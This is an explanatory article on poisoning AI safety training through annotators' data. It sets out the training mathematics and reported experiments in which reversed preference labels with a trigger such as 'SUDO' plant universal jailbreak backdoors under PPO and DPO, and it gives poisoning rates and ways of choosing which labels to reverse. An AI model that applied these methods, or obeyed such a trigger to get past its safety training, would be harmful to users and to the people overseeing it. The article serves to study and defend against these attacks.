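# Could a contractor poison the safety training of an AI model?

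## How safety training data is made and who can change it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from huge collections of web text. After this first stage of training, a model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. AI companies therefore add a second stage, called post-training, to teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The part that teaches refusal is called safety training. Much of it relies on data made by annotators, people who write prompts and example answers and judge which of two answers is better. Many annotators work through vendors, outside companies that recruit and manage them for an AI company.

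Anyone hired to write these records can also write bad ones on purpose. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change how a model behaves. Its best-known form plants a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a chosen word, phrase or pattern. How much damage an annotator could do by poisoning data depends on what happens to a record after the annotator submits it.

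### From the annotator's screen to the model

An annotator might write a request for help planning a bank robbery, along with the refusal the model should give. Together they form a refusal example, which is used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to imitate example answers. Alternatively, the model produces two answers to the request and the annotator picks the better one. That choice is a preference label, and AI companies use these labels in two main ways. The older way is to train a separate reward model on the labels to score answers, then use a reinforcement learning method called proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train the language model to earn high scores. The newer way, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the labels themselves, without a reward model.

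**Supervised fine-tuning.** Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, write the SFT objective as

$$\pi_{\text{sft}} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{sft}}}\big[-\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the example answer, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{sft}}$ is the dataset of such pairs. $\pi$ is the language model (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning), and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it writes exactly $y$ when given $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. $-\log \pi(y\mid x)$ is near zero when the model would almost certainly write the example answer and grows as that answer becomes less likely, so minimizing the average makes the model more likely to write the annotators' answers. $\pi_{\text{sft}}$ is the resulting model.

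An annotator who writes demonstrations controls every word of the record, both $x$ and $y$. OpenAI collected data this way for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the company hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing marketplace Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. They wrote the example answers for an SFT dataset of about 13,000 prompts, and they also wrote some of the prompts. Refusals are usually a minority of an SFT dataset. In the one Sanderson and colleagues built for their experiments, 4,500 of 24,500 records were refusal examples and the rest were ordinary instructions.

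**Reward model training.** A preference label says only that one answer beat another, and the reward model has to turn many such verdicts into scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the chance that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ to the gap between their scores:

$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

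The score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$, $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores, the sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 2 gives 0.88. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

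$\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}$ is the dataset of preference labels, $y^+$ is the answer the annotator preferred, and $y^-$ is the one they rejected. $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the quantity training reduces.

An annotator has less control through this formula than through SFT. The model usually writes both answers, and the annotator decides only which one is $y^+$, though in many setups the annotator also wrote the prompt $x$. A reversed label can still have a large effect. Suppose the reward model already scores the right answer 2 points higher. A correct label then changes the scores little, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap is only 0.12. With a reversed label the slope is 0.88, about seven times as steep, and in the opposite direction. The formula treats a surprising label the same way whether the annotator is correcting the model or lying.

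Some companies ask for a ranking instead of a single choice. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The training loss divides by the number of comparisons, so a long ranking does not give the contractor extra weight.

**PPO.** With a reward model in hand, the company trains the language model to write answers that score well:

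$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{sft}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{X}$ is the set of prompts for this stage. For each prompt, the current model writes an answer $y$, and the reward model scores it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized.

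PPO is the usual way to climb toward this goal, and its particular contribution is to keep each step small. In the notation of *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), with $\rho_t$ in place of the paper's $r_t$ to avoid confusion with the reward, each update maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

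The index $t$ runs over the pieces of the answers, each a word or part of a word. $\rho_t$ is the probability that the updated model gives to that piece, divided by the probability the model gave it before the update. $\hat{A}_t$, the advantage, estimates how much better that choice turned out than expected. "Clip" limits $\rho_t$ to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, making a good piece more than 1.2 times as likely in a single update does not increase the objective any further. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, explains that maximizing the objective without a constraint would lead to excessively large updates. Clipping limits the size of an update whatever its direction, so it does not protect against a reward model that scores the wrong answers highly.

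No human label appears in either formula. Annotators influence this stage only through the reward model $r$, which their labels shaped, and possibly through some of the prompts in $\mathcal{X}$. Companies differ in whether they reuse annotators' prompts. OpenAI took its 31,000 PPO prompts for InstructGPT only from users of its API, the interface through which customers send text to the model. Anthropic reused the prompts from its annotators' conversations. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports 137,000 of these, along with 369,000 generated by a language model. With reuse, a phrase that an annotator typed once can appear both in the data that shapes the reward and in the prompts the model is trained on. Rando and Tramèr (2023) assume this reuse for their attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors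 from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They also point out that a malicious annotator can no longer choose or label the model's answers during PPO, because the reward model scores them.

**DPO.** Rafailov and colleagues removed the reward model with a piece of algebra. The PPO-stage goal above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

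$\pi^*$ is the ideal model for a given reward, and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it sums over every possible answer. But the equation can run backwards, from the model to the reward: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the two $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. Let $s(x,y)=\beta\,[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)]$, which is positive when the model has become more likely than the SFT model to give answer $y$, and negative when it has become less likely. The loss is the one for the reward model with $s$ in place of $r$:

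$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log\sigma\big(s(x,y^+)-s(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the SFT model. The updates are largest where the model's ranking disagrees with the label, so a reversed label has extra influence, as it does in reward model training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, groups DPO with other methods that take gradient steps directly on preference data. The annotator still controls the prompt and the choice between two answers, but the label now directly trains the model that users will talk to, with no second training phase in which its effect might fade.

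### How Anthropic collected its preference data

Researchers who study attacks on preference labels rarely have the money to hire their own annotators, so they corrupt an existing dataset, usually the one that Bai and colleagues built at Anthropic. Rando and Tramèr poisoned its harmlessness portion, and so did Sanderson and colleagues.

Anthropic hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, and on Upwork to hold open-ended written conversations with a model. At each turn the model produced two responses, and the conversation continued from the one the worker chose. For the helpfulness data, workers chose the better response. For the harmlessness data, the company asked them to "red-team" the model, or attack it to expose its faults. They tried to provoke harmful output and then chose the *more harmful* response, and training treated the other response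 as the preferred one. The core dataset holds 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, about four per conversation.

So one person wrote the prompt and also judged the answers to it. Meta used the same arrangement for its Llama 2 model, according to *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024). This helps an attacker because a backdoor needs both a trigger in the prompt and a matching false verdict on the answers, and a single worker could supply both. Rando and Tramèr note that a company could give the two jobs to different people, but Bai and colleagues got good results without separating them.

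Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of Anthropic's early data. Bai and colleagues judged them mainly by spot-checking the sophistication and variety of their writing, and did not filter anyone by the quality of their labels. When Anthropic's researchers later compared labels, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. The company came to rely on some 30 "select" workers for high-priority tasks. A looser group from the general MTurk pool, whom the company knew less well, mostly did red-teaming, which produced the data that taught the model what to refuse.

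In the last phase, workers from Upwork could also edit a response, and the company stored the edited version and the original as a comparison. Less than 10% of the data from that phase came from these edits, but in those records the annotator wrote part of an answer as well as the prompt and the label.

These methods come from a 2022 research project that predates ChatGPT, and Bai and colleagues say they did not use sophisticated quality controls. Results from attacks on this dataset apply to a company today only to the extent that it collects data in a similar way.

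### What contractors supply in 2026

Workers now do much more than pick between two answers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an October article on a Chinese news site, follows a writer who took jobs through Mercor, one of the largest vendors. On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, then ideal answers, then long lists of criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Her managers called the customer "the client" and never told her whose model it was. On her second project, she graded real users' conversations with a chatbot.

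A list of criteria like hers is called a grading rubric, and a person or a model can apply it to any number of new answers. AI companies also buy preference data, red-teaming and reinforcement learning environments, according to *Mercor*, a February 2026 profile by Kim, an investment researcher. An environment is a simulated setting where an AI agent practices tasks. Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* describes its parts as the documents and messages of an imaginary workplace, working copies of common office software, and tasks with a "verifier", a rubric or automatic test that checks whether the agent succeeded.

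Only some of this work feeds safety training. The clearest statement is in Anthropic's system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.8. In the passage that ConductAtlas reproduces, the company writes that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing." Preference selection is the labeling job described above. Adversarial testing is red-teaming, which companies also use to measure finished models, so they may not train on the results. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that an earlier card, for Claude 4, lists data from labeling services and paid contractors among the training sources. Neither passage gives the share of safety data that contractors write. Rubrics and agent tasks seem mostly to teach professional skills, but they would matter for safety wherever a criterion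 rewards or penalizes a refusal. A dishonest rubric writer would then affect the grading of more answers than a dishonest labeler, because one criterion grades many answers.

AI systems can also supply safety labels. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used human feedback only for helpfulness in its main models and had an AI system judge harmfulness. This method gives annotators fewer direct chances to corrupt the model's refusals, though people still write the principles that the AI applies.

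### Who could tamper with the data

Rando and Tramèr's attacker is an ordinary annotator with bad intentions who contributes harmful prompts, sees two model answers to each, and labels one as the more harmless. The attacker has no access to the model's internals and cannot change anyone else's records. Most published attacks on preference data assume roughly this level of access, which three kinds of people could have. The first is a malicious annotator who took the job to do harm or turned against the company later. The second is an annotator who was bribed or threatened, and who may have years of honest work on file. The third is a stranger working under another person's account, which the trade in annotator accounts makes possible. To the company, all three look like one worker doing assigned tasks, but different precautions could stop them. A background check may catch the first, is unlikely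 to catch the second, and examines the wrong person in the third case.

An intruder who can edit a vendor's stored records is a stronger opponent than a single annotator, because they could reverse honest annotators' labels and rewrite example answers in bulk. Mercor suffered a breach in 2026, but copying a vendor's records is different from altering them. The intruder would also have to make the edits before the vendor delivers the data, because later edits would not change the delivered copy.

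Several attackers might attack the same model without knowing of each other. Sanderson and colleagues formalize this case, with separate adversaries who poison the SFT data and the preference data and don't know each other's goals or budgets. A company that buys demonstrations from one vendor and preference labels from another is vulnerable to such attacks.

AI companies have only recently begun to treat these platforms as a source of risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic conceded in 2026 that its first Risk Report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The article also describes how a few contractors at labeling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Anthropic's models, including the powerful Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. This was unauthorized use rather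 than poisoning, but it shows that some people with this kind of access will go beyond their instructions when they find a way.

### Backdoors, skew and careless work

An attacker may want either of two things. With a backdoor, the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Sanderson and colleagues measure this with the attack success rate,

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}}}\big[\pi_{\text{final}}(T(x))\in\mathcal{B}\big]$$

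where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}}$ is a set of test prompts, $T(x)$ is prompt $x$ with the trigger added, $\pi_{\text{final}}$ is the finished model, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of behaviors the attacker wants. A good backdoor has a high rate with the trigger and a rate near zero without it. The other goal is skew, a shift in the model's ordinary behavior that needs no trigger, such as favoring one company's products or refusing to discuss a topic. For skew, $T$ drops out of the formula, and the comparison that matters is with a model trained on clean data.

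A backdoor is useful to someone who will type the trigger or sell it to others who will, while skew influences the general public, who never learn of it. Ordinary testing will miss a backdoor because no tester types the trigger. Skew shows in every relevant answer, but a mild preference for one brand is hard to tell from a legitimate pattern in the data.

Careless work differs from both because, if the errors are unrelated to the content, they mostly weaken the training signal. Tired or hurried annotators may mislabel many answers. Suppose a fair annotator would prefer the safer answer with probability $p$, and a share $q$ of labels are reversed at random. The recorded label then favors the safer answer with probability $p+q(1-2p)$. If $q$ is below one half, this value is closer to one half than $p$ is but on the same side, so the reward model still learns which answer is better, though less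 sharply.

A deliberate attacker needs fewer wrong labels to have an effect than careless annotators do. Suppose careless annotators reverse 500 of 10,000 preference labels at random. About 95% of the labels on any given kind of prompt are still correct. Now suppose an attacker reverses only 50 labels, half a percent of the dataset, and puts the same unusual phrase in each of those prompts. If no honest prompt contains the phrase, every label on the prompts that do contain it is wrong. An attacker who wants to skew the model's behavior on a whole subject must compete with the honest labels on that subject, unless they are scarce.

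Harmful requests don't distinguish poisoned safety data from clean safety data, because both are full of them. Anthropic titled its red-teaming instructions "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things", and because each conversation continued from the more harmful response, honest workers produced long exchanges that grew steadily more harmful. A filter that deleted every record with dangerous or offensive text would therefore delete the safety dataset.

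Some types of poisoned record are easier to spot than others. A refusal example should end in a refusal, so a reviewer who reads one that ends in compliance with a harmful request can see that it is wrong. A poisoned preference label is harder to spot because the record contains a harmful prompt, a worse answer and a better answer, just as a clean one does. Apart from the trigger, the only thing wrong is which answer is marked as preferred. Such errors are common in a dataset where researchers and workers disagreed on more than a third of the comparisons they checked.

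## Planting a backdoor through preference labels

An annotator who wants to plant a backdoor through preference labels needs only the access that the job already provides. In the attack that Rando and Tramèr designed, the annotator writes a harmful request, adds a secret word at the end, and marks the more harmful of the model's two answers as the better one. The other annotators label honestly. If the attack works, anyone can later add the word to a request and get the finished model to answer when it would otherwise refuse.

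They called the result a universal jailbreak backdoor. A jailbreak is a way around a model's safety training, and this one is universal because the trigger should work on every harmful request, even on topics the attacker never wrote about. Backdoors in earlier studies had narrower effects, such as making a model speak badly of one chosen target. Most of the experiments used the trigger "SUDO", after the Unix command that runs another command with an administrator's powers.

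For the attack to succeed, the reward model must learn to score harmful answers higher than harmless ones only when the trigger is present, and PPO must then train the language model to give harmful answers under the same condition. Corrupting the reward model took very little poisoned data, but getting the backdoor into the language model through PPO took about ten times as much.

### How 212 labels reversed a reward model

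Rando and Tramèr simulated the annotator by editing the harmlessness portion of Anthropic's dataset, about 42,500 comparisons. They picked comparisons at random, added the trigger to the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. The share they altered, called the poisoning rate, ranged from 0.5% to 10%. They attacked two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They first trained each version with SFT on the preferred answers from both the helpfulness and the harmlessness data. For simplicity, the SFT data included the poisoned comparisons, but the attack also works when that data is clean.

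They then trained reward models and tested them on about 2,200 conversations not used in training, once as written and once with the trigger added. Accuracy here means the share of conversations in which the reward model gave the safer answer the higher score.

| Poisoning rate (harmlessness comparisons) | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
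| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

An accuracy of 50% would mean that the trigger had made the reward model's rankings no better than chance. Below 50%, the model scores the harmful answer higher more often than not. The clean 7B model matches the human labels only 73% of the time, so a trigger that reversed all of its rankings would lower accuracy to about 27%. The 7B model poisoned at 5% was already close to that floor, at 28.2%, so doubling the poison to 10% could add almost nothing. Poisoning at 0.5% had already caused about two thirds of the largest possible drop.

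That lowest rate corresponds to 212 comparisons. One sentence in the paper gives it as 0.05%, which is a misprint, since 212 is 0.5% of the dataset.

The reward models' accuracy without the trigger hardly changed at any poisoning rate, so a company that tested one on ordinary conversations would find it as good as a clean one. Larger models were no more resistant to the poisoning, at least between 7 and 13 billion parameters.

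Rando and Tramèr also tested whether an attacker could manage with fewer labels by choosing which ones to poison. One simulated attacker used a clean reward model to find the comparisons with the widest gap between the safe and the harmful answer, and poisoned only those. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. At 3% poisoning, accuracy fell to 29.0% with this method and 38.2% with random choice. At 0.5%, random choice worked better, with accuracy of 42.5% against 49.1%. Overall, they judged the two methods about equal. Poisoning only conversations about murder gave similar results, as did using six other triggers, including a single character and a long invented word.

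### Why PPO needed ten times as much

Rando and Tramèr next tested the finished chat model. They generated answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, then scored them with a clean reward model. They removed the trigger before scoring so that it couldn't affect the score. In both sizes of model, the backdoor first appeared at a poisoning rate of 5% and was stronger at 10%. They report sample answers and the spread of scores, but not the share of requests on which the trigger worked, so "successful at 5%" means only that the trigger made answers clearly more harmful at that poisoning rate.

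In one sample, a user asks whether to run over a person who is blocking the car. The 13B model poisoned at 4% dodges the question with or without the trigger. At 5%, it dodges without the trigger and says yes with it. At 10%, both models reply with only an ellipsis when the trigger is absent, which any tester would notice.

The reward model's accuracy can't explain a threshold at 5%. At 4% the 7B reward model had already reversed most of its verdicts (30.4%, against 28.2% at 5%). But accuracy records only which answer scores higher, and PPO also responds to how much higher. The solution to the PPO-stage goal shows why that matters. If the model can either comply with a request or refuse it, the ideal trained model has

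$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{comply})}{\pi^*(\text{refuse})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{sft}}(\text{comply})}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(\text{refuse})}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(\text{comply})-r(\text{refuse})}{\beta}\Big)$$

The first fraction on the right is the SFT model's tendency to comply, and the exponential is the effect of the reward. Suppose the SFT model refuses 99 requests in 100, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the poisoned reward model scores compliance higher by 0.3, the ideal model complies about 17% of the time. With a gap of 1, it complies more than 99% of the time. Both reward models would count as fully reversed in the table above. Rando and Tramèr found that the reversed gap widened as they added poison, most of all on conversations where the clean reward model had scored the right answer higher by the widest margin.

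The attacker cannot supply harmful answers during the PPO stage, so PPO also has to find them by trial and error. With 0.5% poisoning, about 212 prompts in this stage carry the trigger. Suppose, for illustration, that the model complies with one in a hundred of them. A single pass over the data then yields about two harmful answers for the corrupted reward model to reward, compared with about 21 at 5% poisoning. Rando and Tramèr give the same general explanation, that more triggered prompts make it easier for PPO to find the behavior that earns the reward.

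One of their experiments helps separate the two explanations. They ran PPO twice over data poisoned at 3%, so the model trained on about 2,550 triggered prompts, compared with roughly 2,130 in one pass at 5%. This produced a backdoor, which one pass at 3% had not done, but it was weaker than the one from a single pass at 5%. So exposure to the trigger matters, but extra exposure did not make up for a less corrupted reward model.

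A 3% poisoning rate was also enough for an attacker with a narrower aim. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only conversations about murder, choosing the most harmful ones, the trigger worked on murder and had limited effect on other harmful topics. Training the model for helpfulness as well as harmlessness made no difference.

They also suspect that PPO resists poisoning because honest annotators disagree so often that the whole method has to tolerate wrong labels, and that tolerance may extend to malicious ones. This is reasonable, but the reward model is trained on the same noisy labels and was compromised at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The obstacle therefore seems to lie mostly in the second phase of training.

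PPO helped the attacker in one way, by making the backdoor work on new prompts and topics. Models that went only through SFT on the poisoned data did not acquire a backdoor that generalized like this. During PPO, the corrupted reward model scores answers to thousands of triggered prompts, and from those scores the language model apparently learns a general rule about the trigger rather than a set of particular replies.

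### What the 5% figure assumes

Rando and Tramèr list several conditions behind their result, the most important being that the company reuses annotators' prompts for PPO, as Anthropic did. In a pipeline like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the trigger would probably never appear during PPO, so even a complete reversal of the reward model wouldn't affect the language model's training. The 5% figure therefore doesn't apply to such a company, where the true figure could be much higher.

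They also assume that nobody checks the labels and that one person both writes the prompt and judges the answers.

The experiments may also overstate or understate how well a real attack would work, because the answers in Anthropic's dataset came from Anthropic's own models, not from the LLaMA-2 models under attack. A real annotator would see answers from the model in training and could adapt the prompts to it, which Rando and Tramèr could not simulate. But a model that has already learned some caution will often produce two refusals, leaving the annotator no harmful answer to prefer.

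Their training runs were also fragile. Some models, including ones with successful backdoors, produced badly formatted or useless text, and the researchers had to adjust settings and add examples of broken output to keep training stable. The experiment doesn't show whether a company with a better pipeline would get cleaner models that are just as easy to poison.

Rando and Tramèr thought that 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. In this dataset, 5% is about 2,100 comparisons, and whether that is a lot depends on how much of the data one annotator produces.

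### Does DPO make the attack easier?

DPO leaves out the stage that stopped the weaker attacks. The poisoned record already contains a harmful answer marked as preferred, so the language model doesn't have to generate one during training, and each update shifts probability toward that answer. The attack also doesn't depend on the company reusing the annotator's prompts, because the records themselves are the training data. These differences suggest that an attack on DPO should succeed at a lower poisoning rate than one on PPO.

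In the first large test, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used the same harmlessness data and the same kind of attack on three models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma). Their main result is that an attack on DPO requires poisoning only 0.5% of the data, while an attack on PPO requires at least 4%. But the 0.5% applies to an attacker who carefully chooses which comparisons to poison. When the researchers poisoned comparisons at random, as Rando and Tramèr mostly did, the attack on DPO required 4 to 5%, about the same as for PPO. The two methods also gave similar results when tested side by side at 10% random poisoning.

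They tried four ways of choosing which comparisons to poison. The first was random. The second used a model already trained with DPO on the clean dataset, and picked the comparisons where that model most strongly favored the correct answer. The third was based on the direction in which each comparison pushed the model during training, and the fourth spread the chosen examples across different kinds of harm. Picking by the clean model's preference worked best. Picking by direction beat random selection, and adding variety brought no improvement.

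To measure the damage, they had a clean reward model score answers to 200 test prompts, with and without the trigger. The numbers below are the differences in score after five passes over the training data. Zero means the trigger had no effect, and higher numbers mean more harmful answers.

| Model | 0.5%, random | 0.5%, selected | 1%, selected | 4%, random | 5%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
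| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 | 4.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 | 3.57 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.0 | 5.25 | 6.27 |

In Llama 2, poisoning a selected 0.5% of comparisons came fairly close to the effect of poisoning a random 4%. In Mistral and Gemma it had only about half the effect. One percent is a fairer figure to quote, because at that rate selected poisoning roughly matched or beat 4% random poisoning in all three models. The effect also depended on the number of training passes. Pathmanathan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate Llama 2's answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). With 0.5% selected poison, the average was 2.09 after two passes, close to the 1.99 for random poison, and 3.42 after five. The models were also easier to poison when the researchers lowered $\beta$, which let the models drift further from their starting point.

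An annotator at a vendor could hardly choose comparisons this way, because the method needs the complete dataset and a model already trained on a clean copy of it. The attacker must then reverse the highest-scoring labels, most of which belong to other people. Someone inside the AI company, or an intruder with write access to the whole dataset, might be able to do this, but a single annotator has only their own records. Pathmanathan and colleagues checked whether an attacker could choose the examples with one model and use them against another, and found that the best examples mostly differ from model to model. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top half-percent of examples, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. The study did not test whether a person could pick good examples by eye, so the figure for a well-informed annotator could lie between the figures for random and selected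 examples.

*SAFER* (2025), a paper on the safety of reward models, cites 0.5% as enough for a backdoor under DPO but does not mention that the attackers selected their examples by computation. It also cites 2024 work by Wu and colleagues, who manipulated models by reversing 0.3% of preference labels, which they too had selected by computation.

### Why the choice of labels matters

Pathmanathan and colleagues propose that their selection method works because DPO makes its largest updates where a label contradicts the model's ranking. Reversing the comparisons that are easiest for a clean model therefore produces the largest errors. They suspect that PPO resists this tactic because its two phases of training dilute the effect.

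This may be only part of the explanation. A reward model trains on a loss of the same form as DPO's, so it too should react most strongly when easy comparisons are reversed. Yet when Rando and Tramèr tried something similar on their reward models, it did not help the attack at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out the effect of a reversed label exactly, for a simplified form of DPO. In their version, a fixed list of numbers $\psi(x,y)$ describes each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the model learns only how to weight those numbers. Reversing one label then changes the gradient, the direction and steepness that guide each update, by

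$$\Delta g=\beta\,\big[\psi(x,y^+)-\psi(x,y^-)\big]$$

where $y^+$ is the answer that the honest label preferred. The state of the model appears nowhere in this expression. A reversal does two things at once: it takes away the pull of the correct label and adds the pull of the wrong one. For a comparison with a gap of 2, those pulls have strengths of 0.12 and 0.88. For one that the model finds completely undecided, they are 0.5 and 0.5. They always add up to 1.

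So in the simplified case a reversal has no extra force just because it surprises the model. What counts is the difference between the two answers, and whether the differences from many reversed labels add up in the direction the attacker wants. Finding the smallest set of labels that adds up correctly is computationally hard in general. Yang and colleagues also prove a minimum. If $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean loss at the model the attacker is aiming for, an exact hit takes at least

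$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

reversed labels. The further the clean data pulls the model away from the attacker's goal, the larger $g^\dagger$ is and the more labels the attack needs.

This theory covers only changes to labels, with the prompts left as they were. It does not directly cover backdoors, which also add a trigger, and in a real language model the effect of reversing a label does depend on the state of the model. Still, the theory suggests that "pick the surprising ones" is too simple a rule. Pathmanathan and colleagues found a method that works well on three models, but why it works is not fully understood.

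A second theoretical result bears on the comparison of DPO with PPO. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, considered an attacker who adds comparisons of their own making in order to turn the model into a particular target model. They compared the number of comparisons this takes under DPO with the number it takes when the company trains a reward model first, and proved a bound of the form

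$$n_{\text{DPO}}\;\ge\;\kappa\; n_{\text{RM}}$$

in which $\kappa$ grows with the distance between the target and the model that training starts from. An attacker who wants a very different model may thus find DPO the harder method to poison, because DPO tends to keep the model near its starting point. When the target is close, or the honest dataset is large, the bound has no force.

A backdoor is arguably a nearby target, because it changes the model's behavior only on prompts with the trigger. The analysis shows that DPO is not inherently easier to poison, but it covers simplified models and an attacker who knows everything about the training, so it cannot settle which method is more vulnerable to an annotator who plants a trigger.

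One experiment also found that poisoned DPO data had a limited effect on what models wrote. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO runs in which 10% of the comparisons favored an answer with a negative attitude toward AI over a similar answer without it. After training, a Pythia model preferred the attacker's answer on 98.7% of the poisoned comparisons, up from 6.5%, and a Qwen model did so on 99.6%, up from 1.3%. But when the models wrote answers to new prompts, the planted attitude appeared in only 30% of cases for Pythia and 7% for Qwen.

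The likely reason is that the DPO loss rewards a wider gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected answers. Training can widen that gap by making the rejected answer less likely while the preferred one stays rare. This is probably less of a problem for an attacker who wants the model to comply with harmful requests. A model has usually learned from web text how to comply, so making refusals less likely may be enough to make it comply. An attacker who wants to plant a new opinion also has to make that opinion likely.

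### Other ways of learning from preferences

Baumann (2024), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, tried Rando and Tramèr's attack on DPO and three related methods, each of which changes what a false label can do.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and the rejected answer. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so a comparison can keep changing the model long after the model has learned to favor the preferred answer. IPO stops widening the gap once it reaches the target, so a small number of false labels should distort the model less. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single answers marked as good or bad rather than from pairs, so an attacker would mark a harmful answer as good instead of reversing a comparison. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines SFT and preference training in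 one step, training the model both to imitate the preferred answer and to rank it higher. That should remove the obstacle that the Pythia and Qwen models presented, because a poisoned record makes its harmful answer more likely in absolute terms, not only relative to the rejected answer.

Baumann questions the robustness of all four methods, but IPO is the most plausible exception. *PoisonBench* (2024), a set of standard tests for poisoned preference data, includes attacks in which a trigger makes the model less helpful or more harmful. According to Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, IPO was significantly more resistant to these attacks than DPO. This result fits the reasoning about the fixed gap, but a company can't infer from it how much poisoned data IPO would withstand.

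### Newer models

The LLaMA-2 models in the original experiment date from 2023. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack on newer models, with the same trigger and the same Anthropic data, and found that it worked at a poisoning rate of 1%. Under DPO, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 71% of the test prompts with the trigger at that rate, and to 87% when 10% of the data was poisoned. More surprisingly, 1% was also enough under PPO, where Rando and Tramèr had needed 5%. The attack success rate was 62.5% for Gemma-2B and 62.3% for Llama-3.2-3B.

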